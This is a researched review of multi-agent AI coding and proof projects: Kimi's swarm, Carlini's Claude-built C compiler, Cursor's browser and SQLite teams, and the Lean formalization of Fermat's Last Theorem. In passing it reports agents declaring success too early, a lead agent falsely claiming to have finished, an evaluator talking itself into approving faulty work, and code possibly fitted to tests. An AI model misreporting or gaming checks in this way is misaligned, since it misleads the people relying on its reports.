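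K2.6 also introduced a trial feature called Claw Groups, which lets people and agents built on other models join the team. If an agent fails or stalls, the lead agent can reassign the task or divide it differently. This addresses the problem in the invented example, where one slow lookup delays everything.

The swarm now runs on Kimi K3, released in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and a context window of a million tokens, about four times K2.5's. A single agent can therefore read far more before its context overflows, which should reduce the team's advantage on tasks like BrowseComp. K3.1 Pro followed in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as K3 with further training. It did very well in outside tests by the firm Artificial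 Analysis, but a general ranking of models can't show whether the swarm helps.

### Outside work on the same idea

Other researchers can download and test K2.5, but its training is harder to reproduce. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) attributes this to Moonshot not publishing the full details of its algorithm. The technical report gives the form of the reward, for example, but not the values of λ₁ and λ₂ or how quickly they fall. The survey treats K2.6's 300 sub-agents as a description of the product's scale, not as new evidence about training. Moonshot also did not compare its trained lead agent with an untrained one that had the same tools and sub-agents, so its scores don't show how much the training contributed.

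Two other groups have trained lead agents with related rewards. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a small model to split tasks among agents and tools, with separate rewards for correct answers, a valid output format, varied and parallel calls, and efficiency. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) froze the agents that carry out the work, as Moonshot did, but subtracted the cost of running them from the lead agent's reward, so a hundred sub-agents that save no time would lower the reward. Both projects make the general approach more credible, but they can't confirm Moonshot's figures because they trained different systems.

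*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) identifies a remaining problem with making the lead agent wait for its sub-agents. The lead agent hears from a sub-agent only when the job ends, often after dozens of steps. In the invented example, the lead agent would learn that the long lookup had gone wrong only after all 40 steps, and starting a new sub-agent then would lose the old one's unfinished work. The delay also affects training, because the final reward arrives only after several rounds of such jobs. The paper proposes letting the lead agent adjust a sub-agent's instructions and tools while the sub-agent is still working, and using the sub-agents' feedback as a training signal along the way.

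## A C compiler written by sixteen agents over many sessions

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a project with no lead agent, unlike Moonshot AI's swarm and Anthropic's research system. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spend two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Together they wrote 140 million tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token context window 700 times, so the work had to span many successive sessions.

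### An endless loop of fresh sessions

To keep the agents from stopping early, Carlini ran Claude Code in a loop, a program of a few lines that starts a new session whenever the last one ends. The agents acted without asking permission, so each ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Every session began with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the current piece, work out what to do next, and continue until the compiler was perfect. The loop had no stopping condition, but one agent accidentally shut down its own.

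An agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. A shared repository gives it the code, the history of every change, and progress notes that agents are instructed to keep up to date. Agents stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had already failed. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) counts 32 directories of source code, each with a file explaining its design in detail.

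Notes can be wrong or out of date, so the agents also needed tests to find out what was broken. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise an agent will solve the wrong problem. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made, and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block any change that broke working code.

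He also adapted the tests to the agents' limitations. The tests printed only a few lines, to save room in the context window, and put the details in a file that an agent could search for the word ERROR. Agents can't tell time and would run tests for hours, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample differed from the others' but stayed the same between runs, so the agent could notice when it had broken something. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests, so catching everything still takes an occasional full run.

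### Compaction, fresh starts and written notes

Carlini's loop discards the conversation instead of compacting it, and relies on files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, explains why compaction alone had not been enough. When developers asked Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website, it tended to attempt everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the site worked and declare the job finished.

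Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job from the rest. In that session, the agent wrote a list of more than 200 features, marked them all as failing, and set up a progress log and a repository. In each later session, the agent worked on a single feature and left the code tidy enough for someone else to continue. According to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it. In Carlini's project, the failing tests served the same purpose as this list.

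Whether a fresh session works better than compaction depends on the model. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, from March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran describes "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hurried to finish as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, but a fresh session with a careful handover note did, though it used more tokens and added delay. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the problem, so Rajasekaran went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the fresh starts had become "dead weight" for that model. Carlini's sixteen agents needed shared files in any case, because they could not all work in one conversation.

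Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes ways to limit what a summary loses, such as keeping the latest turns word for word or changing the summary instructions. Anthropic's hosted agents also keep a complete log outside the context window and can reread it.

Evidence that such a log helps is thin. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared 176 settings across four models and found that letting models recover text removed from their context did not improve accuracy, because they rarely looked it up. Managing the context helped mostly by preventing failures from context window overflow. But these were ordinary benchmark tasks, and a log may be more useful in a project that lasts for weeks.

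The timing of compaction can matter too. Wang and Akella (2026) report in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* that it decided whether Opus 5.5 finished building a social-network server within a 100,000-token context. They ran each setup only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

### How the agents shared the work

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git, which manages the shared repository, forced the second to choose another. After finishing, an agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

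The agents had no other way to communicate, and none set priorities for the rest, unlike in the tree-shaped teams Cursor later built. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. No agent had to wait for the slowest member of a batch, as the lead agent does in Anthropic's research system.

Two things reduced the risk of the conflicting decisions that Yan warned about at Cognition. The agents could read each other's finished code, which contains far more detail than a summary, and they started from a common design. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the project's history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that the first major change had laid out the basic architecture all at once, following the classic structure of a compiler. Later agents therefore had fewer large decisions to disagree about.

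Carlini also did some of what a lead agent would do. He assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, which models often write when they overlook an existing function, and others to work on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, its design and its documentation. A commentator quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) objected that an engineer constantly had to redesign the tests and find workarounds when the agents got stuck. The objection is fair, because although Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, he decided much of what the agents worked on by choosing the tests.

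### When every agent hit the same bug

At first the work was easy to divide because the test suite contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

The agents then moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is a single large task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. No agent could reach the next bug until the first was fixed, so almost all the work became sequential and, consistent with Amdahl's law, sixteen agents were no better than one.

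Carlini solved this with GCC, an established free compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. If one of 64 files is causing the failure, an agent can find it in six more builds by switching half of the files still in question to GCC each time.

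The random selection also gave the agents different bugs to fix. Suppose 20 of the kernel's files expose bugs and each agent tests a random 5% of all files. On average, each agent then gets one of the 20, and each of the others has only a 5% chance of getting the same file. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required a further search.

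The team became useful again without any change to the agents. A person saw how to make a sequential job parallel, which was possible because a correct compiler already existed.

### The finished compiler and its limits

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

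On x86 processors, the compiler relied on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux, because Claude's version took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were unfinished when Carlini published his account, but later versions include working ones. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these shortcomings, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

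More sessions had therefore stopped bringing much progress. The effect of the number of agents is harder to judge, because Carlini did not report a run with one or four agents for comparison. The advance over Opus 4.5 suggests that the model mattered a great deal, but he did not give the budget or team size for the earlier attempts.

### Was a compiler an easy case?

Few programming projects can draw on as much existing material as a C compiler, including a published standard, large test suites and several free compilers. Critics quoted by InfoQ complained that Claude had trained on the code it was supposed to reproduce. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but the model still had what it learned in training. Lattner thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. He doesn't object to this, having learned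 from GCC himself, but he found nothing new in the design and compares it to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

The task was not trivial, even though the material was familiar. Opus 4.5 presumably trained on much the same material and still fell short. People also find C difficult. The computer scientist George Necula expected to spend two weeks on software for analysing C programs and was still fixing bugs a year later.

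A more serious concern is that the agents may have built something that works only on the tests. Lattner saw signs of this in the code and predicted that the compiler would do poorly on other programs. John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, checked this prediction. In earlier results, the compiler silently produced wrong output for 14 of 101 programs from one of these tools and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026) used the second tool to find bugs and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix them. After 11 fixes, the compiler showed no further errors on around 200,000 new programs from each tool. The true failure rate for such programs is therefore probably below 1.5 in 100,000.

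This is good evidence against Lattner's prediction, at least for the parts of C that the tools cover. Regehr had not used the first tool to find bugs, yet its failures disappeared too, so the fixes were not narrowly tailored to the tests. But the 11 bugs were basic ones he would not expect in a serious compiler, and Carlini's tests had missed them. So the tests may have caused some of the limits Carlini ran into, though Regehr also used a different model for the repairs.

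The project is strong evidence that agents can do a large job when a precise standard, thorough tests and a working example already exist. Rewriting an old program in a new language often meets those conditions. The project is much weaker evidence that agents can build new software, where someone first has to decide what the program should do.

Anthropic has tried using another agent to supply the missing judgment. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, so he had a separate agent click through each application and report faults. In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. A team with a planner and an evaluator built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because it would initially find real problems, then reason its way to approving the work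 anyway. It still missed some bugs, so it was a much weaker check than a compiler's test suite.

### Code that nobody has read

The project left Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, uneasy. When agents work alone, he writes, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, though it rarely is. He worries that programmers will deploy software they have never checked themselves.

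Claude wrote all but one paragraph of the project's public page, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*. In that paragraph, a person advises readers not to use the code because "none of it has been validated for correctness", and warns that Claude's claims on the rest of the page may be false. One limitation listed on the page is that the compiler accepts but ignores _Atomic, a marker C programmers use to stop parts of a program that run at the same time from interfering with each other's data. A program that depends on _Atomic could compile, pass its tests and still occasionally corrupt data.

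Even Regehr, an expert on compiler bugs, did not study the 11 repairs Codex made. He says he doesn't know whether they are good in any sense beyond seeming to work.

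## Cursor's agent teams, from a web browser to SQLite

Carlini's sixteen agents chose their own work. The coding company Cursor had tried a similar arrangement on a larger job, a web browser, but switched to planning agents that assign tasks to other agents. When Cursor presented the browser in January 2026, outside programmers found that its code did not compile. In July, after redesigning its system, Cursor ran the old and new versions on the same task, a comparison that Carlini's compiler project lacked.

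### From one agent to two thousand

Wilson Lin, a Cursor engineer, began the browser as a side project in November 2025. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, he describes asking Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model lost track of the work, got stuck on difficult details and declared success far too early.

Lin then had agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two could claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as one to three would have. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but a larger problem remained. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's agents may not have had this problem because they had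 hundreds of separate failing tests to pick from.

In a later version, one lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. It stalled at random, did the coding itself or claimed to have finished, apparently because it had too many jobs. The final design separated planning from coding and let planners start more planners. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

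The main run lasted about a week without human intervention and produced over a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin said the run peaked at about 2,000 agents, with about 300 on each machine. The agents could consult the official web standards and compare screenshots of their pages with a reference image.

### What critics found in the code

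Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that compiling the browser produced 34 errors. The programmer also checked the last 100 commits, or saved changes, and found none that compiled cleanly.

The errors were partly a result of Cursor's design. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole team, and many agents would try to fix it at once. Cursor therefore let agents commit small errors and relied on other agents to repair them. Lin describes the error rate as small and constant, but such a rate can still mean that the code almost never compiles. If errors arrive at random every ten minutes on average and each takes half an hour to fix, an average of three are present at once, and the code is free of errors only about 5% of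 the time. Lin later concluded that such a project needs a separate, cleaned-up version for release.

Cursor soon published a version that compiled. Willison ran it on 19 January and found the pages legible and mostly correct, with some badly drawn buttons and icons (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, did not work yet. One agent had switched it off while others were still building that part.

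Critics also disputed that the browser was built "from scratch". nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that it used existing libraries to read HTML and CSS, the languages that describe web pages, and another to run JavaScript, although Cursor's chief executive had advertised a custom JavaScript engine. According to Lin, one agent had borrowed the existing engine to avoid waiting for other agents to write the project's own. The agents had also used a library for much of the page layout, because Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. Willison saw the browser's drawing errors as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. The browser is best described as partly original, with several important borrowed components.

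Code quality was another problem. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti", according to R&D World. Posting as polyglotfacto, he objected that it broke a rule in the web standard about which waiting jobs a browser must run after it redraws a page. Comparing screenshots would probably not reveal such a mistake.

embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. A basic browser therefore didn't require thousands of agents. But a skilled programmer directed this agent throughout, whereas nobody could redirect Cursor's agents once a run had started.

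By July Lin was describing the browser as a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

### Planners, workers and clean contexts

The July system still has planners, which do all the planning but never write code, and workers, which write the code. A planner splits a goal into parts and gives each part either to a worker or to another planner, which splits it again. For a database, the first planner might separate reading queries from storing data, and a planner below it might divide storage into pieces small enough for one worker. The result is a tree, with more branches where the task is more complicated.

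When a worker in the browser project finished its task, it sent its planner a report of what it had done, including any concerns and departures from the plan. The planner could respond by assigning new work without waiting for the other workers.

Lin suspects that the tree works mainly because it keeps each agent's context clean, more than because agents work in parallel. A single agent on a large job has to keep track of the overall goal and where it is in the job while working on the details of the code, and it tends to forget the goal or do the details badly. In a tree, planners' contexts don't fill up with code, and each worker can use its whole context for one piece.

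Layers of planners can greatly reduce how much each agent has to read. Suppose a job has 1,000 pieces and each produces a 500-token report. A single lead agent would have to read 500,000 tokens, more than fit in a 200,000-token context window. If each planner instead oversees ten agents, 111 planners on three levels can manage the job, and each reads only about 5,000 tokens of reports. But the top planner reads only summaries of summaries, so important details can be lost before they reach it.

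Moonshot AI's search results fit Lin's explanation, since a single agent that could clear its context achieved most of the team's gain. Cursor could test the explanation on software by having one agent work through the same tree piece by piece, with a fresh context for each piece, but Lin doesn't report such a run.

### Coordination failures and their remedies

Hundreds of agents change code faster than ordinary programming tools can handle. Git, which Carlini's agents also used, often makes users wait their turn. The browser team peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour with Git. Cursor then wrote its own version-control system, which has peaked at around 1,000 commits a second. Every change passes through this system, so Cursor also built several of its fixes for coordination failures into it.

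One failure, which Cursor calls "split-brain design", happens when two planners unknowingly build the same concept in different ways. It is a larger version of the mismatched game parts that Cognition's Yan warned about. Cursor's remedy is to have planners settle design questions before they delegate, and make sure no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

Two planners can also keep reversing each other's changes even when they know about each other. Merge software can't settle a disagreement about design, so agents record their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents conflict, another agent reconciles them, and the references show which code has to change.

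Workers are bad at resolving conflicts when they edit the same file. To do it properly, a worker would have to stop and learn what the other was doing, so instead it overwrites the other's change or abandons its own. A neutral agent now merges the conflicting changes. This partly restores the role that Lin had removed from the browser team, but the new agent acts only when changes conflict.

Conflicts are especially common in large files that many agents edit. Each agent adds a little, and none is responsible for keeping the file short. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks new commits until another agent splits it up.

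Agents can also be too cautious. They have learned from working with people not to touch a project's core code, even when it needs to change. Cursor therefore lets an agent break other parts of the program on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. When the affected code fails to compile, the agents responsible for it follow the error to the comment and update their code.

To catch other mistakes, Cursor uses several reviewers with different information or different models. One might see everything a worker did, while another sees only the finished code. Three reviewers that each catch 60% of errors would together catch about 94% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they all missed the same errors. Lin believes the reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the work, but gives no results comparing work done with and without them.

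The agents also maintain a "Field Guide", a set of notes whose index every new agent receives. Its length is limited, so the agents must choose what to keep, ideally unexpected discoveries.

Several of these remedies rely on the Rust compiler to reject code whose parts are no longer compatible, so they would not work for a task such as a market analysis.

### The SQLite experiment

Cursor tested the redesign on SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs. The agents had to implement everything in its 835-page manual in Rust, without the original code, its tests, a working copy or internet access. Cursor scored their databases on sqllogictest, a collection of millions of queries with known answers. Cursor never told the agents that the collection existed, so they could not fit their code to it. Carlini's agents, by contrast, had worked directly from tests. Cursor also read the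 finished code to look for shortcuts.

Both designs ran with the same four combinations of models and the same time limit. After four hours, the new teams scored 73% to 85% and the old ones 11% to 77%. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the new team reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before two hours had passed. The table shows how their work differed.

| | Old design | New design |
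|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5: commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Grok 4.5: merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Grok 4.5: conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Grok 4.5: separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Fable 5 planning: final lines of engine code | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Opus 4.8 planning: final lines of engine code | 19,013 | 4,645 |

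Most of the old team's activity was evidently wasted. Its 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor's new planning rules are meant to prevent such duplication. The new team averaged only about one commit every seven seconds, so its success didn't depend on a version-control system that can handle 1,000 commits a second.

Part of the drop in conflicts comes from making fewer commits. The old team had about one conflict per commit. If the new team kept up its early pace for four hours, it had at most about one conflict for every two commits. The conflict rate still improved, but by far less than the total number of conflicts.

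All the new teams eventually passed the full suite. The old team also passed it with Fable 5 as planner, and reached 97% with Opus 4.8. For those two models, the redesign mainly made the work faster and the code shorter. The difference was more basic with Grok 4.5, because its old team was getting further out of control when Cursor stopped it.

The task, models and time were the same, so the experiment is good evidence that the redesign as a whole helped. It can't show which changes mattered, because Cursor introduced many together. It also doesn't test the planner-and-worker tree, since the old design had both roles too. Cursor did not report matching token use, and it describes only one run for each design and combination. It chose a task the old design had struggled with, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would on an average task.

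The experiment provides even less evidence about whether more agents help, because Cursor did not compare the teams with a single agent given the same budget, or vary team size while keeping everything else fixed.

A perfect score also covers only part of what a database has to do. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that the suite doesn't test recovery after a crash, heavy simultaneous use, or the file locks that stop two programs from damaging the same data. The version Cursor published lacks these locks, as well as the standard interface through which other software uses SQLite. It came from an additional run with Opus 4.8 in both roles, so outsiders can't use it to check the code behind the main results. Cursor graded that run only informally. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training, as Claude had seen existing compilers.

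### What a cheaper worker saves

Cursor also wanted to know whether a team needs its most expensive model for every job. It argues that only a few decisions, such as how to divide the task, require one. Once the planner has turned those decisions into clear instructions, a cheaper model can carry them out. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each run with the new design:

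| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Using Composer as the worker, instead of the same model as the planner, cut the cost by a factor of 3.8 when Opus planned and 9 when Fable planned. These are the most direct comparisons because the planner stays the same. But Cursor only informally graded the runs in which Opus or Fable filled both roles, so it isn't certain that the cheaper teams did equally good work.

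Cursor instead emphasises the cost of the workers, which was $9,373 for GPT-5.5 and $411 for Composer under Opus, or 23 times less. Token use explains a large part of this gap, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to prices. By The Decoder's own figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so GPT-5.5's workers must have used at least 3.9 times as many as Composer's. The price per token can therefore explain a factor of about six at most.

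The cost of a run also depends on how much work the planner creates for its workers. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but planning with it cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. But its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, which made the whole run 67% more expensive. The Fable team also wrote about twice as much engine code. Using Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker cost less than the Fable and Composer team, so a mixed team isn't always the cheapest.

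The results also depend on how well Cursor's prompts suit each model. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5, but the newer model fell into "runaway spirals" and Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts. The perfect scores therefore leave out a model that is known to have failed with these prompts.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings. SpaceX now owns the company, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model, so the three cheapest teams all used a model from Cursor or its owner. In September, Cursor began selling a similar arrangement called Projects, in which a coordinator that writes no code can direct thousands of sub-agents. Lindh reports in *Introducing Projects* that people who mainly use it merge six times as many proposed code changes. Those users chose the product themselves and may have had more work that suited it. The number of merged changes also doesn't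 measure how much useful software they produced.

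## Fermat's Last Theorem, formalized by dozens of agents and then by a thousand

Cursor's databases could answer every query in the test suite and still lack features that no query covered. Mathematical proofs can be verified more strictly, because a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem over eleven days in August 2026. In November, a team of 1,000 agents produced another in 28.7 hours. The second team also had a newer model, different tools and a head start, so the shorter time can't be attributed to team size alone.

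### What Lean can and can't check

The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book around 1637, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995.

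Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, and both teams used one called Lean. An author first writes an exact statement and then a proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A Lean proof has to include the obvious steps that papers for human readers skip, and instead of citing centuries of published work, it can build only on what someone has already formalized, mostly in a community library called Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with £1 million of funding over five years.

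Lean's kernel rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks, and nobody has to read the proof first. This matters most for large teams, where hundreds of agents may otherwise have to wait for one reviewer, as Cursor's did. A Lean proof also covers every case, whereas the tests for Carlini's compiler missed 11 basic bugs.

But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. A statement with an impossible condition is easy to prove but useless. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of the statements with accepted proofs matched the intended mathematics. In a project with one goal, people can limit this risk by checking only the final statement and the definitions it uses. An intermediate lemma with the wrong meaning may be useless, but it can't make Lean accept a false final theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem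 is unusually easy to check because it takes one line and needs only elementary arithmetic.

### Proving the top before the bottom

Formal proofs also suit parallel work because an agent can use a result before anyone has proved it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, a statement about high-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. On their platform, Prove2Me, an agent submitted a Lean proof of the theorem that assumed four smaller statements. Lean could immediately confirm that the theorem follows from them. Each of the four then became a separate problem, which another agent could solve without downloading the main proof. Once all four are proved, the platform marks the main theorem as proved too.

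An agent that needs a missing result can therefore assume it and keep working, whereas Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bug when compiling the Linux kernel. The critical path is then mostly the time it takes to split the theorem into small enough statements, plus the time it takes to prove the slowest one.

This also avoids most of the conflicting decisions that Yan warned about at Cognition. An agent that uses a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement, and Prove2Me does not let anyone edit a statement after submission. So two agents can prove neighbouring lemmas by unrelated methods, and the results will still fit together.

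The risk is that an assumed statement turns out to be false, and then every proof that relies on it has to change. This happened in the Sensitivity Conjecture project, when one agent built on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The lemma lacked a condition for a boundary case. The first agent wrote a corrected version, which completed that part of the proof.

### Why the early attempts failed

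Claude's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem did not use the Prove2Me platform. Anthropic says the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that developed Prove2Me, says they also duplicated work.

Prove2Me keeps the state of the project outside any agent's context window, in a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. An agent that has just started, or has lost its earlier record to compaction, can search the graph for statements that still need a proof. Carlini's agents used a simpler system, a list of failing tests and a folder of claimed tasks, but neither showed how one task depended on another.

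Prove2Me also stores each statement separately from its proof, so a new proof affects no other file. When agents share a set of Lean files, changing a lemma, even just its proof, can force the computer to recompile everything that depends on it. Earlier projects with large teams therefore merged changes through a single queue, which became their bottleneck. Prove2Me requires a description of each statement in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing lemma before writing their own.

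The coordination platform probably accounts for much of the success, because the agents had failed by losing track of the project and the platform was designed to prevent that. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success, but Anthropic's account describes other differences. The successful run had a new harness built around the platform, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set up the test, also helped design Prove2Me.

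### Eleven days in August

The run began in the early hours of 7 August. The agents wrote their own intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. Another agent caught it before any agent had spent time on a proof, by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. On the ninth day, the agents found a false statement, corrected it and finished the whole branch above it in less than three hours.

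The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, they had allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, one of the main ingredients of the proof. They finished it that evening. Later, one agent took two hours and 16 minutes to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part.

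At 10 pm on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement. Two of the deepest parts of the argument still depended on it, and within seconds the platform marked them and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The team had used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof contained 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

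During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, took the opening steps from the plan of Buzzard's project, and adapted 106 files from that project and another. Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's proof was already correct at 99.9% and says the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. The run is therefore evidence that a team of agents can complete an enormous job when the method is already known, but not that it can find the method itself.

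### Checking the whole proof, and its defects

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming the statements it relies on. It can therefore miss errors in how the proofs connect, such as two lemmas that each depend on the other. When a colleague asked that night whether the theorem was finished, an agent decided its answer had to mention the independent check still to come. Over the next two days, Anthropic recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built them all as a single project. Two outside checking tools, including an independent version of Lean's kernel, also accepted the result.

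The Next Web reports that Buzzard compiled the proof himself and looked for signs that the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean. About 100 lines were neither definitions nor proofs, and they turned out to define a harmless shortcut. He considers a hidden trick extremely unlikely.

The proof is correct but badly written, partly because the agents worked so independently. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When Anthropic moved the project to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Mathlib could not accept the work in this form, and its volunteers already have thousands of proposed changes waiting. With a verifier, people don't have to read a proof to know that it is right, but they still have to read it to learn from it or maintain it.

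### A thousand agents with a database

Anthropic did the November run without Prove2Me or the researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls it a "toy experiment" to see whether agents could manage with general-purpose tools. Each of the 1,000 agents ran an early version of Fable 5.2 in its own virtual machine. Anthropic had previously tried putting a whole team on one machine, but the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

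The agents received 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. For safety, Anthropic ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access, with automatic checks before each action and a later review.

Agents shared their work through a Git repository and a Postgres database. The repository held the Lean files and plans. Each agent worked on its own branch and submitted finished proofs to the main version, where a grader checked them. The database held instructions, tasks and notes. Agents used it to claim tasks, share what they had learned and record what they had finished.

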